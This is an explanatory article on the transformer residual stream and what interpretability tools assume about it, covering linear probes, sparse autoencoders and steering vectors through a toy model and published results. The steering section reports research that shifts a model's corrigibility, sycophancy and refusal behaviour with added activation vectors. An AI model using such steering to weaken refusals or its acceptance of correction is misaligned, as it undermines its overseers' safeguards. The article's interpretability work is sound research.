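# The residual stream and what interpretability tools assume about it

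## How the residual stream works and five properties tools may need

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer passes information to later layers by computing a vector (a list of numbers) and adding it to a running sum called the residual stream. Most tools that researchers use to read a model's internal state, or to change its behaviour without retraining it, work on vectors from this stream.

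Interpretability tools were developed for one standard design, but they don't all need the same things from it. Some need only a vector in which a concept shows up as a direction. Others need the stream to be a plain running sum, or need to know which part of the network added what. These differences mattered little in practice while nearly every model shared the design. They matter more now that some developers alter the sum, run several streams in parallel, or add memories that bypass the stream.

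### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A learned table, the embedding, maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers. A prompt of ten tokens becomes ten vectors, one at each position, and these are the starting values of the residual stream.

Each layer then has two sublayers, an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. At each position a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with key vectors from the same position and every earlier one. It converts the comparisons into weights that are positive and sum to one, uses them to average value vectors from those positions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix that brings it to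 the size of the stream. For position $i$ the head's output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight on that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The weights settle which positions the information comes from. The two matrices settle what the head takes from them and in what form it arrives.

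An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically $4d$ of them, called neurons. It then applies a non-linear function to each neuron, such as replacing negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

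Transformers normalise their vectors to keep magnitudes in a workable range. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm, meaning that it normalised after each addition and so rescaled the running sum itself. In a pre-norm transformer, each sublayer normalises only the copy it reads, which leaves the stream itself unchanged, and a final normalisation comes just before the unembedding.

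Pre-norm became more common than post-norm because it is easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that at the start of training a post-norm model has large expected gradients near its output, so the learning rate has to start very small and rise gradually. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with this warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models without warm-up did about as well as post-norm models with it. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) lists GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among the models that adopted pre-norm, and *DepthBench* (2026) calls it the predominant choice in modern language models. However, according to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, deeper layers in pre-norm models often contribute less and less, which helps to explain why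 designers keep reconsidering where to put normalization.

### The running sum

Let $x_l$ be the stream vector at one position after $l$ sublayers, and let $F_l$ be the next sublayer, with its normalisation counted as part of it. The whole design then comes down to one update:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

(When $F_l$ is an attention block it also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Substituting the update into itself gives $x_2 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1)$, and after $L$ sublayers

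$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} F_i(x_i).$$

At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus every sublayer output so far. This holds even with normalisation, because a pre-norm model applies it inside $F_i$ rather than to the sum.

The formula's terms add up exactly, but they are not independent, because each sublayer computes its output from a total that already contains the earlier outputs. Subtracting one term from the sum therefore gives a different result from removing that sublayer and running the model again.

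The residual update predates the transformer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced blocks of the form $y = F(x) + x$ for image classifiers, but applied a non-linear function, the ReLU, after each addition. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the unrolled sum requires two conditions. The skip path, which carries $x_l$ around the sublayer, must leave the vector unchanged, and nothing may be applied to the total after the addition. The 2015 block violates the second condition, as does a post-norm transformer. When He and colleagues moved the non-linear function inside the branch, both conditions held, and the error of a 164-layer classifier on a standard image benchmark fell from 5.93% to 5.46%. They also trained a 1,001-layer network. Pre-norm transformers similarly move normalisation inside the branch.

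### A shared channel

The name "residual stream", and the habit of treating it as the central object in a transformer, come from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to reverse-engineer transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

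A sublayer reads the stream through an input matrix and writes to it through an output matrix. If $W_O^1$ is the output matrix of an early layer and $W_I^2$ is the input matrix of a later one, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ describes how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called such products virtual weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds on this idea and counts two components as connected when the directions one writes along align with those the other reads from far more closely than expected by chance.

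Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the stream has room for many separate messages. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to non-overlapping subspaces without interacting. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative. Space is still scarce, though. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLPs below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the MLPs above. They saw only hints that some neurons and heads free up space by cancelling earlier writes.

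Their last claim was that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning its individual coordinates are no more special than any other directions. If you rotate the stream and apply matching rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model computes the same function. *ARO* (2026) states this for RMSNorm, which commutes with rotations. So an analyst should look for meaning in directions, and has no reason to expect any particular coordinate to stand for something.

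Trained models turned out to break this symmetry. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them took extreme values in a typical layer. Rotating the parameters of a trained model hardly changed its loss, so the architecture itself had no preferred axes, as the theory predicts. By elimination, they came to suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training one 12-million-parameter model twice. Excess kurtosis, a statistic that measures extreme coordinates, rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. This result fits the Adam explanation,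 though one small model cannot settle the matter for large ones. More generally, architecture alone does not determine what a trained model computes, because training selects among the computations the architecture allows.

### A toy model

The running example is a model small enough to work out by hand. Its stream has two coordinates, and its vocabulary has two words, A and B. The unembedding takes the score of A from the first coordinate and the score of B from the second. The example covers only the last position in the prompt and omits normalisation.

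The embedding is $(1, 0)$. One attention head finds something at an earlier position and writes $(0, 2)$, which brings the stream to $(1, 2)$. An MLP then reads the second coordinate, takes its positive part $r$ (the coordinate itself if it is above zero, otherwise zero), and writes $(r/2, -r/2)$. Here $r = 2$, so it writes $(1, -1)$. Altogether,

$$(1, 0) + (0, 2) + (1, -1) = (2, 1),$$

and the model picks A by 2 to 1.

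The toy model also has a virtual weight between the head and the MLP, since the MLP reads only the coordinate that the head writes to, not the one that holds the embedding. If we remove the head and rerun the model, the MLP reads zero and writes nothing, which leaves the stream at $(1, 0)$. Deleting the head's term from the sum above, without rerunning the model, would instead give $(2, -1)$.

### Five properties

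Interpretability tools assume five properties of the residual stream. Some hold in any pre-norm transformer, trained or not, while others are claims about what training produces.

| Property | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Complete state | The stream vectors at one depth, over all token positions, determine everything the model computes afterwards | Architecture |
| Additive updates | The stream at any depth is a plain sum of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs | Architecture |
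| Separable components | Named parts, such as attention heads, each write an identifiable vector | Architecture |
| Output coordinates | The model's final vocabulary matrix gives a usable reading of an intermediate vector | Architecture at the last depth, training everywhere else |
| Linear features | A concept corresponds to a direction in activation space | A finding about trained models |

Tools differ widely in which of these properties they need. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on stream vectors, finds a direction in the stream regardless of how the vectors were produced. A steering vector, which researchers add to the stream to change the model's behaviour, also depends on directions. The logit lens applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer, so it needs the stream there to be in output coordinates. Dividing a logit among attention heads requires the stream to be a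 plain sum, and we must know which component wrote each term.

Complete state is the property with the most direct proof. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive it from the architecture: queries, keys and values are fixed functions of the stream vectors, and no information reaches later sublayers by any other route. Models cache keys and values to save time, so Qasim and colleagues recomputed both from the stream in six models of up to 4 billion parameters. In every layer with full attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit. They also ran a 135-million-parameter model on two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language of France, and replaced the second run's stream with the first's at each of the model's 30 layers. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same probabilities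 as in the first run. Because this result follows from the equations, the experiment is best treated as a check that real implementations have no hidden channel.

The check ran into a problem in Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited stretch of preceding text. Simple recomputation from the stream in those layers cut accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. Qasim and colleagues attribute this to their procedure, which bypassed the window's rules for position and masking. If they are right, the stream still holds everything the model has computed about the text, but resuming the computation also requires those rules. They did not test larger models or models with mixture-of-experts layers.

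The words "over all token positions" are needed because attention reads other positions, so the vector at one position does not determine what later sublayers write there. In the toy, the embedding $(1, 0)$ alone does not determine the head's write of $(0, 2)$, because the head took its information from an earlier token. Once the head has written, only the MLP remains, and $(1, 2)$ is enough to determine its output. "Afterwards" refers only to deeper sublayers in the same pass. A newly generated token starts at the bottom of the stack, where attention reads what earlier positions held at shallow depths.

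Any pre-norm transformer meets the two conditions of He and colleagues, so its updates are additive. Normalisation makes the stream harder to read. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final sum by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the logits are not a linear function of the stream. But Elhage and colleagues show in an appendix that every other part of normalisation is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves a single divisor, which every term in the sum shares. On any given prompt, an analyst can therefore treat the divisor as a constant and split the logits term by term. Comparisons between prompts, or between paths that pass through different normalisations, need more care.

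A little algebra shows that the components are separable. Code usually concatenates the outputs of all heads in a block and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which makes the block look like a single unit. Splitting that matrix into one piece per head turns the product into a sum of one vector per head. An MLP's write splits in the same way into one vector per neuron, plus a constant. This guarantees only that each part has an identifiable output. Whether a head does one intelligible job has to be checked in each model. The split also doesn't extend to an MLP's inputs, because its non-linear function acts on their total. If two heads had together raised the toy's second coordinate from $-1$ to 2, the architecture would not determine what share of $r$ was due to each.

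The residual stream is designed to be in output coordinates only at its final depth, where training fits the final vector and the unembedding to each other. An intermediate vector has the same number of coordinates, so it can be multiplied by the same matrix, but nothing in the architecture ensures that the result is meaningful. It may still be, because whatever a sublayer writes stays in the stream until the end unless a later sublayer cancels it. A component at any depth can therefore make a word more likely by writing along that word's unembedding direction. In a model with no layers, the unembedding is applied directly to the embedding, and the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

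However, much of the stream may have nothing to do with the next word. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding mostly involve a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the others free to carry information between layers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a vector affects the unembedding's output only through its projections onto vocabulary directions, and suggests that producing the logits probably takes far less information than the stream carries. A reading in output coordinates can therefore be accurate about the vocabulary and still miss the other information in the stream.

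Linear features are the least certain of the five properties and the most widely used. The hypothesis is that a concept, such as the text being in French, has a direction $\phi$ whose projection $\phi^\top x$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version has better support, because probes succeed on many concepts and models, single directions steer behaviour, and dictionaries of directions learned from activations contain many that researchers can interpret. The survey also lists counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces,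 and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to ground the property in the architecture. It argues that attention passes information on through linear maps and that the unembedding is also linear, so any feature that passes through these interfaces must occupy a fixed subspace. This explains why treating features as directions works as often as it does, but it proves less than the tools assume. A subspace can have several dimensions, and a concept may trace a curve inside it that no single direction captures. MLPs are also nonlinear, and they can decode information stored in forms that a linear probe would miss. Researchers therefore still have to test whether a given concept has a direction in a given model.

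## Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a linear probe to check whether a chosen concept has a direction in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without a list of concepts, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. Both tools need access to a vector, and linear features are the only one of the five properties they rely on.

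### How a probe works

For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a text is in French, a probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts and labels each one 1 or 0. The researcher then runs the model on them and saves the vector at one layer and one position, often the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed. An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy over the $n$ examples,

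$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[t_i \log p_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $t_i$ is the label of example $i$. This function is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The probe then has to be right about texts that it was not fitted to. Without that check its accuracy means little, because a probe with thousands of coordinates and few examples can fit even random labels.

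In the toy model, the stream after the head is $(1, 2)$ if the head has found something and $(1, 0)$ if it hasn't. A probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -1$ gives 0.73 for $(1, 2)$ and 0.27 for $(1, 0)$, so it detects whether the head has found something.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs start from the hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a model represents many more concepts than its stream has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. These interfere little as long as few are active at once. An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

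$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how active that direction is. The standard loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

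Training an SAE requires no labels. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens of web text and collected its stream vectors at layer 12 of 26. Their dictionaries had 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension of the stream. At each step, the SAE encoded and decoded a batch of about 4,100 vectors, and the optimiser changed the SAE's weights to lower the loss. One training run took about 12 hours on a single GPU. To label a feature after training, researchers gather the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model writes a description.

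Training can lower the penalty on $z$ without making $z$ any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also makes the activations of features that are present too small. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each vector, and BatchTopK SAEs keep $k$ per vector on average over a batch.

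### What the residual stream adds

Neither formula contains a term from another layer. The vector $x$ can come from anywhere in a network, and the training procedure is the same whether the network made $x$ by adding to an earlier vector or by replacing it.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed probes for image classifiers, a year before the first transformer. Its smallest example is a digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. This network has no running sum, since each layer's output replaces its input. Probes still worked throughout, and after training their error fell at nearly every step through the network. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50, which has skip connections. The probes' error on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, fell from 94% after ResNet-50's first block to 31% after its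 last.

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers also train SAEs on the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks, as well as on the residual stream. Each of these outputs is one sublayer's contribution before it is added to the stream, so it is not a running sum. Attention outputs are the least studied of these sites. For MLPs, Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders, which learn the map from an MLP's input to its output.

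Still, the residual stream is a convenient place to work because it is a complete state, so an analyst doesn't need to guess which component holds a concept. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains SAEs on the stream at every layer of three image models for a similar reason, to preserve the flow of information and avoid the complexity of the attention blocks. Hand labelling of about 6,600 features showed that early layers mostly had features for colours and lines, while later layers had more for objects and their parts.

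The stream also has the same width at every depth, so probes at all depths are the same size, and directions from different tools belong to the same space. Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, an image classifier whose first layers produce a few million numbers each. A single probe there could take up several gigabytes, so they kept only a random subset of the numbers. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used the transformer's shared space to train a language model to write text that activates a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B. They trained it only on activations and SAE directions, but the model also worked on steering vectors. From the text it wrote, a judge model picked the right concept out of ten for 95.8% of 334 steering vectors.

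What a sublayer writes tends to persist, so a probe placed a few layers too deep may still find the concept it is looking for. In the toy model, the MLP changes $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$ and leaves $(1, 0)$ unchanged, so you can still tell from the second coordinate whether the head found something.

### The same feature at many depths

Because information persists in the residual stream, SAEs trained at every layer can learn the same fact more than once. In the toy example, the fact the head writes changes the stream by $(0, 2)$, and after the MLP the change is $(1, 1)$. Suppose we train one SAE at each point, with both decoder biases at $(1, 0)$. The dictionary after the head needs the direction $(0, 1)$, and the dictionary after the MLP needs $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both directions represent the same fact, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71, so an analyst could easily count them as two features.

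Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found a great deal of this carried-over content in real models. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from the stream at one layer to the stream at a later one. It explained a large share of the later layer's variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, though less in Gemma as the layers moved further apart. Ordinary SAEs have to learn this predictable content again at every layer. Their solution, the residualized SAE or ReSAE, trains only on what the map leaves unexplained:

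$$r = x_{\text{later}} - (A\,x_{\text{earlier}} + c).$$

Adding the map's prediction back to the SAE's output rebuilds the later vector. This formula involves another layer but doesn't require additive updates. Since $A$ and $c$ come from data, the method should work in any design where one layer's vector is roughly an affine function of an earlier layer's.

They trained dictionaries of 65,536 directions at four layers of Pythia, with $k$ from 40 to 320. For Gemma, they fixed $k$ at 160 and used sets of four to seven layers, spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart.

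| Measure | Model | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance recovered, across all $k$ | Pythia | 82.3–90.2% | 78.0–86.4% |
| Average cosine similarity of a direction to its nearest neighbour, $k = 80$ | Pythia | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Accuracy of probes on five features, $k = 40$ | Pythia | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Score for removing a spurious attribute, $k = 160$ | Pythia | 0.035 | −0.022 |
| Rise in cross-entropy with all chosen layers replaced, across spacings | Gemma | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
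| Accuracy of probes on one feature, spacing of 4 | Gemma | 78.6% | 84.0% |

ReSAEs recover less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but replacing the real activations with their reconstructions does less damage to the model's predictions. When every chosen layer in Gemma was replaced in one pass, prediction error rose by 0.743 with ReSAEs, about half the rise with ordinary SAEs. That is still a large increase, which roughly halves the probability the model gives to the correct next token. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values of $k$, and ReSAEs overtook them at $k = 160$.

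ReSAEs also did worse at removing a spurious attribute, where the aim is to switch off features tied to an irrelevant property while keeping the information a classifier needs. Poduval and colleagues suggest that switching off ReSAE features at several layers at once also removes useful information.

Another limit is that a ReSAE leaves out whatever a linear map can predict, which can include part of what the layers in between computed. In the toy model, as long as the second coordinate is never negative, the stream after the MLP is an exact affine function of the stream before it, so the remainder is zero and a ReSAE would have nothing to learn. But the MLP reversed the lead, from B ahead by 2 to 1 before it wrote to the stream to A ahead by 2 to 1 afterwards.

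### Concepts that are not single directions

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both depend on features being linear, so counterexamples to linearity matter more for these tools than changes in architecture. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give one of the clearest in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update a single state vector token by token, to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest GRUs stored all the symbols in the same space and marked each symbol's position by its scale, using a different order of magnitude for each position.

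A one-dimensional version shows why a linear probe fails here. Let two symbols $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the network store $s_1 + 0.1\,s_2$. The possible stored values are $-1.1$, $-0.9$, $0.9$ and $1.1$, for which $s_2$ is $-1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. No single threshold separates $s_2 = -1$ from $s_2 = +1$. But $s_2$ is easy to recover if you first read $s_1$ from the sign of the stored value and subtract it.

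Csordás and colleagues tested for this by editing the state to swap symbols and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked in GRUs with 48 or 64 dimensions, but worked 18% of the time at 256 dimensions and always at 1,024. Edits that assumed different scales worked 83% and 87% of the time at the two smallest sizes. So the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, is false for neural networks in general. The result is weaker evidence about large transformers, because linear storage appeared once the GRUs had enough dimensions. It is more relevant to state-space models such as Mamba, which also keep a recurrent state. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs with those models in mind.

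Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of counterexample inside language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they grouped similar SAE directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months. They also report experiments in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for instance, which day comes a given number of days after another.

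According to Engels and colleagues, an SAE would break up a circle because rebuilding every point from the same two directions would keep both active nearly all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE instead learns many similar directions around the circle. A probe for Monday alone can still succeed, because a straight line can separate one of seven points on a circle from the other six. An analyst who looked at these directions separately would miss the order of the days. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

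Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the weekday circle in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a steady rate and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so the model's behaviour changed in steps. The stable regions also extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes, and activations from ordinary text did not fill the gaps between them. This fits direction-based tools better than the original finding did, since a spoke is close to what a probe or an SAE assumes. The days are still arranged in a circle, but the points between them don't appear to represent anything in the model.

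### Information the model does not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is available. The probe is trained only to match the labels, so its loss doesn't depend on what the model computes next, and later sublayers may ignore the direction it found. Suppose the toy model's stream had a third coordinate where the head wrote 1 whenever it found something, but which neither the MLP nor the unembedding read. A probe on that coordinate would be right every time, but setting the coordinate to zero would never change the output.

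In an extreme case, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of their untrained digit classifier cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The network could not yet classify digits, so the probes were using information in the images that the random transformations happened to make easier to separate. Alain and Bengio point out that in a network where each layer reads only the one before, later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract that information.

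Engels and colleagues reported that an early time of day shifts a weekday's representation towards the previous day and a late time shifts it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation along the circle of weekdays in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour hardly changed. Moving it the same distance along a late-minus-early direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The angle on the circle is slightly correlated with the time of day, but the model predicts the hour from a different part of the activation.

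Only an intervention like this one can show that a model uses a direction. SAE features need the same test, because an SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither depends on what the model does with $x$.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If SAE features are closer to a model's own concepts than raw coordinates are, a classifier built on a few of them should do well when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task they picked the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

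Their main test imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and would do slightly worse on average than if SAEs were not an option. SAEs gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or when one class was rare. With wrong labels in the training data, an SAE classifier was no better than a plain probe. In an experiment on 60 of the tasks, SAE classifiers that used every token of the text seemed to win 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could use every token too.

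They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When a model has no more concepts than dimensions and gives each an independent direction, a label that depends linearly on the concepts also depends linearly on the activations. This need not hold under superposition. In one synthetic test, linear probes trained on data that combined concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3 failed on data that combined 1 with 3, even though every concept had a direction. The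 paper proposes keeping a learned dictionary but working out the sparse code separately for each input, instead of relying on a single pass through an encoder.

Unlike a probe, an SAE can produce a list of candidate features without labelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that often did not match the labels in a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. They later found that an ordinary probe also revealed the errors, though the single SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

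It is less clear whether the model uses the features on this list. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines that had the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or the decoder's directions kept close to random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

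Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose features were linear by design. Each vector was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs recovered about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true directions, but the other three designs found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE's failure is therefore not good evidence against linear features, because SAEs can miss directions that are known to exist.

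## Steering vectors

A probe only has to find information at the depth where it reads. To change a model's behaviour, a steering vector must also be added where later sublayers will read it, and those sublayers must respond to it in the intended way.

### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used it to steer seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes to itself).

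Each training example is a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer at the end and once with the other letter, and saves the stream vector at the letter's position. The steering vector for layer $l$ is the average difference over $n$ such pairs:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(x_{l,k}^{+} - x_{l,k}^{-}\right).$$

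Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share. The answer letters strongly affect the activations, but this effect averages out if the matching answer is A about as often as B. During generation, the researcher adds $\alpha v_l$ to the stream at every position after the user's prompt. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers the model away from the behaviour.

In the toy model, suppose the head finds something in every positive prompt and nothing in any negative one. The stream after the head is $(1, 2)$ for positive prompts and $(1, 0)$ for negative ones, so CAA gives $v = (0, 2)$.

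Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by testing every one with multipliers of 1 and $-1$ on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. A layer can be too early, because activations began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the model. The vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then, though a probe can still work after that point.

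At layer 13 of the larger model, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of $-1$ lowered it to 0.45. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, and adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Scores on a two-option version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 with steering, compared with 0.63 without it. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text noticeably worse, so the experiments used only a narrow range.

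### Two routes to the output

Suppose we add a vector $v$, with the multiplier already included, after $l$ sublayers. Let $x'_i$ be the stream at depth $i$ in the steered run and $x_i$ the stream in the ordinary run. Subtracting one unrolled sum from the other gives

$$x'_L - x_L = v + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1}\big[F_i(x'_i) - F_i(x_i)\big].$$

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream changes the final stream by the vector itself, which the skip path carries to the end unchanged, plus the sum of the changes in what later sublayers write. Those sublayers write something different because they now read a different stream.

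In the toy model, adding $(0, 1)$ after the head changes the stream from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 3)$. The MLP then reads 3 instead of 2, so it writes $(1.5, -1.5)$ instead of $(1, -1)$, and the final stream is $(2.5, 1.5)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. A still leads by 1. Since the probabilities depend only on differences between logits, steering has not changed the prediction, even though the vector points along B's unembedding direction and a probe can read that direction perfectly. If the MLP's output had stayed the same, the final stream would have been $(2, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2)$, a tie between A and B.

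An attention head transforms an added vector in a simple way if its attention weights stay fixed. Leaving normalisation aside, adding $v$ at every position changes the head's output to

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V (x_j + v) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j + W_O W_V v,$$

because the weights sum to one. The head then writes the same extra vector, $W_O W_V v$, whatever the prompt says. In a real run the weights can change too.

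Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured how much each of these effects matters. They used a difference-of-means vector for refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Freezing all attention weights at their values from an unsteered run reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average. Removing the vector from the input to the heads' value matrices reduced it by 47%, and removing it from the input to the MLPs reduced it by 45.17%. So the vector's effect on the heads came mostly through the information they passed on, with little contribution from changes in attention weights. In some cases the raw vector $v$ matched no sensible words in the vocabulary, while the vectors $W_O W_V v$ from individual heads matched words about harm or refusal. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, and steering may work differently for other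 concepts.

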